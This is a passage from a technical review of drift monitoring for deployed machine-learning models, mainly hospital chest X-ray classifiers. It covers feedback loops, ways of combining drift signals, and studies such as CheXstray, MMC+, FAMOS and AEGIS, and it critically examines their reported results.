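The third way is to adjust for treatment statistically. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment within five days or send the patient home without one. If they schedule appointments mainly for high-risk patients, the model's precision looks too low, and the share of its negative predictions that are correct looks too high.

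One correction gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. Suppose doctors treat 180 of the 200 patients flagged for a complication, and 10 of the 20 untreated patients have it. Each untreated patient counts as 10 flagged patients, so an estimated 100 of the 200 would have had the complication without treatment. This gives a precision of 50%, the same as before deployment.

This correction requires two assumptions:

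- *Positivity*: every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If doctors left only 2 of the 200 untreated, each would count as 100, and one complication more or less would change the estimate by 50 points. The more accurate the model, the more closely doctors tend to follow it, and the more likely this problem becomes.
- *Conditional exchangeability*: among patients with the same records, the choice of treatment has nothing to do with what would have happened. If doctors skip treatment for flagged patients who look well, and nobody records how they look, the untreated group might have only 4 complications. The estimate would be 20%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the disease had changed.

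The hospital can't check the second assumption from its data. The adjustment means the hospital doesn't have to deliberately withhold treatment, but if an assumption is wrong, the hospital could still switch off a useful model. To set the weights, the hospital also needs an initial period to learn how doctors respond to the model, and it has no monitoring during that period.

Feng and colleagues also test an approach in which the model predicts a separate risk for each treatment and the monitor checks whether those predictions are too extreme. If the complication model predicts a 50% risk without treatment and 20% with it, then 40 complications among 200 treated patients match its prediction. The approach doesn't need positivity, but it can't detect a change in untreated risk if every patient is treated. Without randomization, it still needs conditional exchangeability.

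Feng and colleagues compared these methods with a naive monitor that ignored treatment, using simulations that raised patients' risk at case 500 under twelve different conditions. The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because precision had already dropped when the model came into use, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Checking the predictions for each treatment was consistently the most powerful of the methods that adjusted for treatment. Randomizing treatment moved patients from the common option to the rare one, so it sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments but slowed it when the change affected those without. A hospital may therefore take on the ethical problems of randomization without detecting changes much faster.

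### Loops that narrow the data

In predictive policing, a feedback loop changes the model's inputs. Suppose a city divides 100 patrols a week between two districts in proportion to the crimes that patrols recorded the week before. Patrols find 12 crimes per 100 visits in district A and 10 in district B. If each district starts with 50 patrols, then, ignoring chance, the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by a factor of 1.2 each week. A gets 86 of the patrols after ten weeks and 97 after twenty, although its crime rate is only a fifth higher than B's.

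*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves with a mathematical model why such a loop occurs. As Adam and colleagues summarize the result, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all the police to one area if the system counts only the crimes that police discover. Also counting crimes that residents report weakens the loop, but Ensign and colleagues show that this can't remove it entirely.

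When a model's use changes its own training data, the harm falls on particular people. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Lum and Isaac on PredPol, a widely used policing program that marked predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots. New arrests there then become training data and lead to still more policing.

Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the system's inputs can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rates. In the example, the city could count crimes per patrol instead of total crimes, which gives 12% and 10% however it divides the patrols. This works only while some patrols still visit district B, so it also requires positivity.

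The monitoring signals are almost the reverse of those in the hospital. The recorded inputs and the predictions both concentrate on district A, and a monitor can detect this without outcome data. The outcomes look fine because patrols in A keep finding crime at the expected rate, while few patrols are in B to notice the crime the system misses. A real shift of crime to A could look similar, so the city would again need some patrols that don't depend on the model.

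Recommendation systems can narrow their data in the same way. If a video service shows a user mostly cooking videos, its records will be mostly of cooking videos, and a model trained on them has little chance to learn that the user would have preferred football. Perdomo and colleagues add that recommendations can change people's preferences, so the user may come to like cooking more. The service can test for this by showing some videos at random, which does far less harm than withholding treatment from a patient.

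## Combining the signals into one drift score

A hospital with separate alarms on its classifier's inputs, activations and outputs has to decide what to do when only one of them goes off. It can set a rule for how to respond to the separate alarms, or merge the measurements into a *drift score*, a single number with one threshold.

### Rules for several alarms

Suppose each of the three monitors has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any window. If they are independent, there are no false alarms in 0.95³ = 85.7% of windows, so the hospital gets at least one in the other 14.3%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted false alarm rate by the number of monitors. A 1.67% rate for each monitor keeps the chance of any false alarm in a window at or below 5%.

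In practice the monitors are not independent, because the classifier computes its activations and outputs from the inputs. If one week brings more elderly patients, all three signals can move together. In the extreme case where the three alarms always coincide, the total false-alarm rate is 5% without any correction. The Bonferroni correction would lower it to 1.67%, which is stricter than the hospital wanted and would make it miss more real drift.

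Correlation also makes agreement between monitors less convincing. Three monitors that each raise a false alarm in 1 of every 20 windows would all do so in the same window about once in 8,000 windows if they were independent, but once in 20 if they always raised alarms together.

The hospital could sound the alarm when any monitor's reading is high, only when all the readings are high, or when their sum is high. Suppose that when nothing is wrong, the readings are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the hospital sets the thresholds so that each rule gives false alarms in about 5% of windows. The table shows how often each rule would detect two kinds of failure.

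| Rule | One reading rises by 3, the others stay normal | All three readings rise by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading is high | 81% | 60% |
| All readings are high | 14% | 68% |
| The sum is high | 53% | 83% |

A serving fault that occurs after the inputs are logged leaves the recorded inputs unchanged, so a rule that requires every monitor to raise an alarm would usually miss it. Summing the signals works best for a change that moves every signal a little, but the threshold has to account for correlation between them. If each pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, a threshold calculated for independent readings gives false alarms in 12% of windows instead of 5%.

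A *joint test* puts all the signals from one case into a single vector and compares the vectors between windows. It can detect a change in how the signals are related. Suppose a bug files each patient's score under the next patient's name. The images and the scores each keep the same distribution, so separate monitors would not detect the bug, and neither would any sum of their readings. A joint test could detect it because large hearts no longer go with high scores.

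A hospital could also train a classifier to combine the readings. This *trained combiner* needs many past windows labeled by whether drift occurred, and a hospital that has recorded one or two failures doesn't have them.

### CheXstray's weighted sum

*CheXstray* combines its signals in a weighted sum. It compares a rolling 30-day window with reference data, using fields from the image header, a vector from an autoencoder, and the classifier's scores. For each of these features, it calculates a statistic mᵢ, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.

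The statistics can't simply be added up, because the KS statistic never exceeds 1 while the chi-square statistic has no upper limit. The researchers therefore calculated each statistic for many windows of reference data and recorded its mean ζᵢ and standard deviation ηᵢ. They also gave each statistic a weight αᵢ, based on how closely it had followed the classifier's AUROC in past windows:

αᵢ = |correlation between mᵢ and the AUROC|

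score = sum over all i of αᵢ × (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

For example, suppose the KS statistic for patients' ages is normally 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and it rises to 0.07. That is 3 standard deviations above normal, and with a weight of 0.2 it adds 0.6 to the score. If the chi-square statistic for the machine's manufacturer is normally 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and it rises to 15, it is 5 standard deviations above normal. With a weight of 0.6 it adds 3, for a total of 3.6. (The published score has the opposite sign, so it falls as drift grows.)

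The weights ignore the direction of the correlation. A feature that changes when the classifier improves counts as much as one that changes when it gets worse, so a high score indicates at most a change in performance, which may be an improvement.

The weights are hard to calculate when the classifier works well in every reference window, because its performance then varies too little to correlate with the statistics. The researchers solved this by adding hard cases to the data, namely sick patients to whom the classifier gave low scores and healthy patients to whom it gave high ones. In their main test, they simulated a failure by replacing images in the stream with hard cases selected in much the same way. The weighted drift score clearly separated the simulated streams by how badly the classifier did, while an unweighted score hardly separated them. The weights therefore suit the kind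 of failure used to set them, but a real failure may look quite different.

The other tests used images that the classifier wasn't meant to receive. When side-view X-rays entered the stream, the AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. Adding children's X-rays lowered the score much more sharply than the AUROC. The researchers introduced all of this drift themselves and concluded that the score was a strong stand-in for measured accuracy. Several of them later tested an improved version on real drift and made a more modest claim.

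### How MMC+ works

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* describes the improved score, MMC+. The researchers tested it on 90,581 chest X-ray studies of 60,062 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier on the first three months of data to detect nine findings, used October to December 2019 as the reference window, and monitored the next 18 months. They used a language model to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

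MMC+ has three components. The metadata component covers 17 fields from the image header and the hospital's records. The appearance component uses a vector of 1,024 numbers from MedImageInsight, a foundation model for medical images. The output component uses the classifier's nine probabilities. For each 30-day window, moved forward one day at a time, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw two random groups from the reference data, each as large as the detection window. Measure the distance between the first group and the detection window, and subtract the distance between the two groups, which is due to chance.
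2. Repeat this 20 times and average the results. Their spread gives a range of uncertainty, which widens when the hospital takes few X-rays.
3. Standardize the distance, using the distances between each 30-day window in the reference period and the rest of that period.
4. Average the three components, giving each a weight of one third.

If appearance is 12 standard deviations above normal, outputs are 15 above and metadata is 6 above, the score is their average, 11. Correlation with the AUROC now determines only how metadata's third of the weight is divided among its fields.

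MMC+ uses distances instead of p-values because p-values are oversensitive in large windows. On the same data, p-values combined with a Bonferroni correction repeatedly crossed the alarm limit when no substantial shift had occurred.

The researchers set the alarm threshold before looking at the drift, using *Cantelli's inequality*. If a quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it is at least T is no more than 1 / (1 + T²). A 1% limit on false alarms gives T = √99, or about 10. The inequality holds for any shape of distribution, but the threshold can be much higher than necessary. If the score followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 would be enough.

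### One alarm in April 2020

The score began to rise quickly in mid-March 2020. Massachusetts had declared a state of emergency on March 10, and the researchers used that date as the start of the drift. They also tried later dates, because a 30-day window at first contains mostly images from before the drift. The table shows how the threshold of 10 performed over 713 daily windows.

| Assumed start of drift | False alarms | Missed windows |
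|---|---|---|
| March 10 | 0 of 234 | 27 of 479 |
| 7 days later | 0 of 241 | 20 of 472 |
| 15 days later | 0 of 249 | 12 of 464 |
| 30 days later | 3 of 264 | 0 of 449 |

All four rows are consistent with a single crossing of the threshold. The score passed 10 about 27 days after March 10 and stayed above it for the remaining 15 months, so the table shows one delayed detection rather than hundreds of separate successes. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days, so each new window adds very little evidence.

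The record of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because the test on new data without drift lasted about ten weeks. If one window ended each day, the 234 windows before March 10 go back to July 2019, and only 69 of them ended in 2020. The others come from months the researchers used to train the classifier or to define the score's normal range, so a lack of alarms there is to be expected.

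### Drift scores and accuracy

The researchers also checked whether the classifier's performance was less stable when the score was high. They called the AUROC stable if it was within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period.

| Finding | Stable windows, score below 10 | Stable windows, score 10 or above | What happened to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
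| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Improved from May 2020 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
| Other abnormalities of the lung's lining | 97.9% | 48.7% | Rose, then dipped |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Rose slightly |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |
| Support devices | 100% | 83.6% | Moved both ways |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% | Moved both ways |
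| Pneumothorax (air around the lungs) | 100% | 100% | Varied widely throughout |

For most findings, a high score coincided with unstable performance, but performance could change in either direction. The two findings with the fewest stable windows were enlarged hearts, which the classifier got worse at detecting, and lung opacity, which it got better at detecting. The researchers therefore describe a high score as a sensitive but not specific sign that performance has changed, and recommend an audit when one appears.

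A low score doesn't guarantee that the model is performing normally either. In 29% of the windows that scored below the threshold, the AUROC for cardiomegaly was already outside its normal range. Some of these windows may have contained early pandemic images. The normal range may also have been too narrow, because the researchers estimated it from three months of data, which contain only three non-overlapping 30-day windows.

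The fall in AUROC for cardiomegaly shows how the weights can go wrong. The change in X-ray views may partly explain the fall. AP views rose from less than 20% of images to more than 40% by mid-2020, and portable X-rays rose from 28% in the reference period to 51% in the test period. But the AUROC began to drop in March, about three months before the marked change in views.

View position had the smallest weight of the 17 metadata fields, 0.0008, because its distribution had barely correlated with the AUROC in the reference period. A rise in AP views from 20% to 40% puts that field about 35 standard deviations above normal but adds only about 0.03 to the score, whose threshold is 10. A shift of about 35 standard deviations in the field with the largest weight, the number of bits stored per pixel, would add about 1.5. The change in views could still affect the score through the appearance and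 output components. But correlations from three quiet months may not identify the fields that will matter in a crisis, so a hospital could give fields with a known medical effect a minimum weight.

It is also unclear how much the combination helped. All three components rose together in mid-March 2020 and stayed high, so a monitor using any one of them might have done as well. The researchers leave to future work the question of how the choice of components affects sensitivity. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one institution and one dominant event, and explain that real drift with a known date is rare in public data. A pandemic is an easy case for a score that averages its components, because it changes the patients, the equipment and the diseases at the same time. A fault that moved only the outputs would have to push the output component 30 standard deviations above normal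 to reach the threshold.

Scores for individual locations were more informative than the overall score. In the emergency room, the score rose sharply and stayed high. In an operating room at an outpatient center, the score's uncertainty range widened as the number of X-rays fell. A 50-day gap in the data followed, but there was no lasting drift afterward.

The researchers also tried a new reference window, October to December 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. This was bound to happen because the new data now defined that range. The model still performed poorly on cardiomegaly, so a hospital that changed the reference without first auditing the model would have stopped the alarm without fixing the problem.

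### A joint test in Ontario

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports less favorable results for combined monitoring. The study used chest X-rays from Ontario, dated 2016 to 2020, and a classifier that looks for 14 findings. The researchers used an autoencoder to turn each image into 512 numbers, appended the classifier's 14 outputs, and applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the combined vectors.

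In the pandemic test, the researchers drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them, then moved both periods forward. The joint test detected a change when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, but only after a delay. Part of the delay probably arose because they lengthened the periods when there were too few patients to supply 500 images.

The Ontario test moves both periods forward, which also explains why its results differ from those of MMC+, which stayed high for 15 months. MMC+ always compares new data with data from late 2019, so it measures how far the hospital's data has moved from a period when the model's accuracy was known. The Ontario test compares recent months with slightly earlier ones, so it signals drift when conditions change and stops once they settle, even if the model is still performing poorly.

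The classifier's AUROC, averaged over all findings, stayed about level throughout the first wave. The researchers take this as evidence that monitoring performance is a poor way to detect drift. For a hospital that wants to know about harm, it also means that the joint test raised an alarm about a change that did not measurably reduce average performance. But opposite changes, like those for enlarged hearts and lung opacity at Massachusetts General Hospital, can cancel out in an average over 14 findings. In some of the Ontario experiments, too, scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

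The researchers then created artificial changes in groups of 4,000 images and compared monitors that used images alone, outputs alone, and both together. The combined monitor was usually more sensitive than the one using images alone, but the one using outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined monitor. Adding 512 numbers about the images therefore improved sensitivity little, at least for these changes and this test. One possible reason is that the image numbers outweighed the outputs, since they would account for 97% of the squared distance between two cases if every number varied equally. The researchers normalized the two sets separately before joining them, but other scalings might give different results.

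The joint test's sensitivity varied between patient groups. It detected the change when 5% of the images were replaced by images of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for inpatients or for patients aged 65 and over. Young adults were only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because the test detected added inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than added outpatients (19%).

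Sample size mattered even more. When the researchers replaced some of the images with X-rays of men, the test with 4,000 images reached the 5% significance level once 40% had been replaced. If half the patients were men to begin with, that would bring their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value did not fall below 10% at any replacement level tested. The pandemic test also used 500 images, which may be another reason it reacted slowly. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

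The researchers' best argument for monitoring inputs alongside outcomes is that an audit with a fixed sample can miss a rise in errors when the population changes. Suppose a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the measured rate stays at 9.2% until someone changes the sample. An input alarm could prompt that change even though the measured accuracy looks stable.

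### The missing activations

*CheXstray*, MMC+ and the Ontario joint test all describe images with an encoder separate from the classifier, and none of them includes the classifier's own activations. The Ontario comparison removed images and outputs from the joint test one at a time, but it could not measure what activations would add to them.

Activations might add information when changes in the outputs cancel out, as in the toy classifier whose two features swapped. They could also help an engineer locate a fault between the input log and the final layer. To measure the gain, researchers would need to build a score from inputs, activations and outputs, remove each signal in turn, and compare the results at the same false-alarm rate. The test would have to include some changes that affect only one signal, because a change that affects all three, such as a pandemic, wouldn't show how much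 each one contributes.

### Trained combiners and votes

Tan and colleagues used simulated data to test several classifiers trained to combine the results of four drift tests. They assumed that a company had past windows labeled by whether drift had occurred, and simulated 170 of them. Fifty had no drift, and the rest had small changes in the features' averages, variances or correlations.

A simple average of the four p-values did very badly, with 23.1% accuracy. If three of the tests don't detect a change, their p-values average about 50%, so the overall average is near 37% even if the fourth p-value is almost zero. If the tests are independent and there is no drift, the average falls below 5% in only about one in 15,000 windows, so the usual 5% threshold is far too strict for this rule.

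The most accurate combiner, a small neural network, reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. Part of this gain came from raising more alarms. The network had a false-alarm rate of 9%, against 4% for the single test, and 12 of the 13 test situations contained drift, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would have scored 92%. Logistic regression on the test statistics is a fairer comparison with the single test because its false-alarm rate was only 5%. Its accuracy was 67.8%, still a gain of about ten percentage points.

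However, the combiners were trained and tested on the same types and sizes of drift, in normally distributed data. All four tests also used the same inputs, so the experiment shows the benefit of combining different statistics, not of combining inputs with activations or outputs. A combiner that has learned to ignore one test could do worse than a simple rule when only that test detects a new kind of failure.

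*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) uses a vote instead of a trained combiner. It monitors sales forecasts and raises an alarm when at least three of its four detectors agree. One detector tests the inputs for drift, and the other three use the forecast errors. Of these three, one compares the errors' recent size with their normal size, one checks their pattern with an autoencoder, and one is a cumulative-sum chart.

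The researchers tested the system on 30,490 Walmart sales series. They injected drift, such as a 20% drop in demand or a tripling of its variability, into a random 20% of products. The vote detected 97.8% of the drift events after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The detector based on error size, used alone, detected 92% and took 12 days.

The reported speed is puzzling. The input tests took 6 days, and the autoencoder's results were between those of the input tests and the error detector. With the same thresholds, a vote that needs three detectors can't pass until the third one reacts, which should take longer than 6 days on these figures. The vote may have used more sensitive settings, or the averages may cover different events, but Alam and colleagues don't explain the difference.

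The design also suits shops better than hospitals. Only one detector works without outcomes, so an alarm always requires at least two detectors that depend on outcomes, which here are actual sales. A shop knows its sales the same day, but a hospital may wait a week for an ultrasound scan.

### Three signals without a single score

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* keeps its signals separate. The study, published in September 2026, ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 old images at one NHS trust and 564 at another. The system monitored the images, the products' findings, and how often human readers accepted those findings. "Federated" means each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results.

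For the images, the system used an outside encoder and a distance that allows for normal variation, much like the Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning. The flags are useful for checking individual images, but they are weak evidence of drift because the researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' distances. The system would therefore flag nearly one image in ten even if nothing had changed.

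The researchers used cumulative-sum charts to compare each product's findings with those expected for the patient's age and sex. Each finding had one chart for too many positive results and one for too few, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The charts signaled drift four times, three times for one product and once for the other. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If the two products had reported 40 findings between them, chance alone would have produced about four signals across the 80 charts.

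The third signal came from eight readers, who accepted or rejected the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, agreement didn't change. At the second, the fitted model implies a rise from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. The readers may have learned when to trust the product, or they may have become less critical of it. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no correct diagnoses for comparison. No reader's record crossed its control limit.

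The study used old images and injected no drift, so it can show that such a system runs, but not how reliably it detects failures. The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so nobody could check whether the images or the products' findings had also changed at the trust where readers' agreement had changed.

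## Using the pattern of signals to find the cause and decide what to do

A flu season, a new X-ray machine or a faulty software update could each produce the same high drift score, but each needs a different response. A hospital that averages its signals into one number loses much of the evidence about which of these caused the score.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

In a prevalence shift, the classifier still ranks patients well, and only its probabilities need correcting. If the share of sick patients goes from π to π′, the hospital can recalibrate each patient's odds of disease:

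new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The pneumonia classifier's share of flagged images rose from 27% to 41%. If this is because pneumonia has risen from 10% to 30% of patients, recalibration should multiply the odds by 3.9, which correctly raises the probability for a flagged patient from 33% to 66%. But if prevalence is still 10% and the classifier's specificity has fallen, only 22% of flagged patients have pneumonia. The same recalibration would then increase the overestimate from 11 percentage points to 44. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) warns that this kind of correction can drastically worsen a model's calibration when the real cause is a covariate shift.

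After a covariate shift, the classifier needs to be validated again. Doctors diagnose a sample of the new kind of image, and if the classifier does well on it, nothing needs to change. If it does badly, the developer can retrain it on such images or use software that makes the new scanner's images resemble the old ones. Roschewitz and colleagues note that such software works for scanner changes but not for prevalence shifts.

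After a serving fault, the hospital should go back to the last software version that worked rather than retrain the classifier. A classifier that had learned to cope with the damaged images could fail when someone repaired the software.

Correcting concept drift requires new labels. If radiologists lower the cutoff for an enlarged heart, a model retrained on the old diagnoses will learn the old cutoff again. If outcomes have changed because doctors act on the model's warnings, the hospital should leave the model unchanged, since retraining could remove the warnings that prevent harm.

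### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that identifies the type of shift without new labels. It uses the classifier's outputs and a *self-supervised encoder*, an outside encoder that learned from images without any diagnoses. The method has five steps:

1. **Detect a shift.** Run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the probabilities for each class, and a maximum mean discrepancy test on the encoder's vectors. Apply the Bonferroni correction across all the tests, and stop if none is significant.
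2. **Estimate the new class shares** from the classifier's probabilities, as if only prevalence had changed.
3. **Resample the reference images to match.** If pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 30%, draw a reference set in which 30% of patients have it.
4. **Compare the encoder's vectors again.** If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
5. **Otherwise, compare the outputs again.** If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a mixed shift. If not, report a covariate shift.

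The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The abstract mentions five datasets, but the method section describes four, one of them merged from three public collections. They created shifts in the data by changing the share of sick patients or women, or the mix of scanners or image sources, and repeated each test 200 times.

| Actual shift | New images | Correctly identified |
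|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Covariate: scanner or image source | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Covariate: share of women | 500 | Over 90% at all but one level of shift |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

The average for mixed shifts combines results that range from 75% on one set of chest X-rays to 100% on the retina photographs. The paper concludes that 500 new images are enough for more than 80% accuracy on every shift and dataset, but three of its five averages for mixed shifts are below 80% even with 1,000 images.

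The method needs tests on both the outputs and the encoder vectors, because each misses many shifts. Tests on the outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, which is no more than the expected rate of false alarms. With 1,000 images, tests on the encoder vectors detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts.

When the researchers used the classifier's own last-layer activations instead of the outside encoder, the test missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even in large samples. With self-supervised encoders, it detected 85% of the changes in the share of women from only 250 images. The outside encoder was therefore more sensitive, but the study did not measure whether the classifier's accuracy had fallen. If accuracy had not fallen, the test on the activations was correct not to signal a failure.

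The method can misidentify the type of shift. Suppose a new scanner raises the scores while prevalence stays the same. Step 2 will overestimate prevalence, and the resampling may then reproduce the new scores. The encoder's vectors still differ, so the method reports a mixed shift, and the hospital may recalibrate for a rise in prevalence that hasn't happened. In a real mixed shift, the scanner's effect on the scores can remain after resampling, in which case the method will report only a covariate shift. Step 4 also treats a non-significant result as evidence of no difference, so with few images the method can miss a covariate shift and attribute the change to prevalence.

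It has no label for concept drift or serving faults. If an update damages only the classifier's copy of each image, the outputs change while the encoder's vectors stay the same, which looks much like a prevalence shift. Recalibration would make the scores look normal again without fixing the fault.

### What the release log and the scanner log add

Information from outside the model can settle some of these cases. Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of such *context*, which they define as anything beyond a model's features, predictions and labels. It can concern the outside world or the technical infrastructure. In their example of a shop with fewer young visitors, an engineer looking for the cause would check the data pipeline's error logs, the age of the stored data, the marketing calendar and news about competitors.

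Companies already use context, but not systematically. An engineer might decide that a 10% change in the share of premium accounts deserves an alert, and record the reason only in a chat message. Leest and colleagues describe how this knowledge then fails to reach other teams. Their review catalogs how studies use context, so it does not show how often context leads engineers to the right cause.

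For the X-ray classifier, the most useful records are the software release log, the list of scanner changes, and separate drift measurements for each site. A software update sent to three sites overnight should change the scores at all of them the next day. A flu season also affects every site, but over weeks. A new scanner affects only its own images, which the manufacturer field in the image header identifies. Roschewitz and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because it reports both as covariate shift. Rotalinti (2026) lists technology that improves measurement accuracy among the reasons health data change, so even an upgrade to better equipment can cause trouble.

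Timing alone is weak evidence, though. If a hospital logs three changes a week at random times, there is about a 70% chance that at least one occurred in the three days before any given alarm. The hospital therefore has to test the suspected cause. An engineer can test a software update by running stored images through both versions. To test a new scanner, the hospital can compare the model's error rate on its images with the rate on images of similar patients from the older machines. Logs also cover only what somebody thought to record, so an empty log doesn't rule out a fault.

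### Choosing an action under a budget

The hospital may have to act before it is sure of the cause. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that chooses an action automatically, taking into account the cost of each action and a limited supply of labels.

The controller compares activations from the model's last hidden layer between two windows. It also monitors how uncertain the outputs are and, when labels arrive, how well calibrated they are. It uses these readings to estimate the probabilities of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift in one subgroup. For example, it might start at 70% for no drift and 10% for each of the others. If the latest readings are six times as likely under covariate shift as under no drift, twice as likely under concept drift, and equally likely under subgroup drift, the probabilities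 become 44% for no drift, 38% for covariate shift, 13% for concept drift and 6% for subgroup drift. The list doesn't include prevalence shift or serving faults, so the controller would have to attribute them to one of these four situations.

Recalibration has a penalty of 0.2 units, passing cases to a person 0.3, adapting the model to recent inputs 1, returning to an earlier version 1.5, and retraining 12. Each label has a penalty of 0.05. For each action, the controller averages the expected benefit across the types of drift, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the penalty. It then picks the action with the highest result. Waiting periods prevent it from retraining or rolling back too often.

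A safety check limits this choice. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

Here π is the number 3.14…, n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is below the limit, the controller may take only actions that use few resources. If it is above the limit, the controller passes cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

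This check needs a lot of labels. With δ at 5% and a limit of 20%, as in the experiments, even a sample with no errors needs about 175 labels to pass. For a hospital classifier with an error rate of 9% and a limit of 12%, the formula requires more than 12,000, and the number grows with every further check. People would have to take over from such a classifier most of the time. Labels also arrive late, by 50 steps in the experiments, so the bound only covers cases from before the delay and can't rule out a more recent failure.

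In a test on a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the controller kept the system within the error limit throughout and recovered from drift in 62 steps. Without the safety check, the system was above the limit for 7 steps and took 98 to recover. With a monitor that only raised alarms, it was above the limit for 46 steps and took 210 to recover.

These numbers can't all be right. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate is back under the limit, so a system that takes 62 steps to recover must have spent 62 steps above it. The policy of adapting the model at every step cost 58 units in total, which is puzzling because each adaptation cost 1 unit and the stream was at least 210 steps long. The proposal is useful as a description of the decision, but I would not rely on the measured gains. All the policies also used the same monitoring signals, so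 the experiment doesn't show what activations contributed.

### Releasing a new version while the old one is in use

When a developer has retrained a model, someone has to decide whether to release it. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a system from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden that keeps this decision separate from the question of whether the current model is still safe. It tests every candidate on a fixed set of cases that developers never use for training, and tests models on each new batch of cases before adding the batch to the training data. It then checks the candidate in this order:

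- **Reject** it if its performance is below a safety floor.
- Send it for **clinical review** if it is only just above the floor, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference.
- Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the new data show minor drift.
- **Approve** it if it passes every check.

A separate *alarm* goes off if the model already in use does badly on the new batch or if the batch has drifted severely. A candidate can be approved while the alarm is on, in which case the hospital has a replacement ready. The worst result is a rejection with an alarm, because the current model may be unsafe and the hospital has no replacement.

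The researchers tried AEGIS on a sepsis model over eleven rounds. The first six used records from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every candidate. The researchers designed the other five to trigger particular decisions, so these five rounds show that the rules work as written but don't measure how well AEGIS detects real failures.

AEGIS's decision in round 8 is questionable. In round 7, a candidate had a sensitivity of 0.702, which was 0.021 below the reference, and AEGIS sent it for review. In round 8, AEGIS approved a candidate with a lower sensitivity, 0.697, and raised the alarm about the old model. According to the paper, the same rules without the alarm would have sent this candidate for review too. A failing model is a reason to replace it quickly, but a hospital might still want a doctor to look at the replacement.

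A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. The drift score appears to be the share of the 34 monitored features that differ significantly, since the reported 0.412 equals 14 out of 34. The second hospital's score was always higher than the first's with batches of 100 patients, but it reached the 0.30 threshold for minor drift only with batches of 500, when it always did so. The score never reached the alarm's threshold of 0.90, so drift alone would not set off the alarm if the model were moved to another hospital.

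AEGIS also monitored models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. The alarm went off whenever performance was lower on the new batch than on the previous one, which would happen about half the time by chance. One alarm went off after the average overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.910 to 0.900, well within the random variation between batches of 200 patients.

Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and their drift score covers only covariate shift. The study used old data throughout.

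### One incident from alarm to reset

Suppose the hospital's X-ray classifier is wrong on 9% of images, and the hospital's limit is 12%. One of its three sites installs new portable machines. Twelve days later, the monitors show drift in the inputs, activations and outputs at that site only.

The release log shows no recent update, and stored images still get the same scores, so a serving fault is unlikely. The header data show that the drift comes from the new machines, which now supply 30% of all images. The radiologists stop relying on flags for those images while the hospital investigates.

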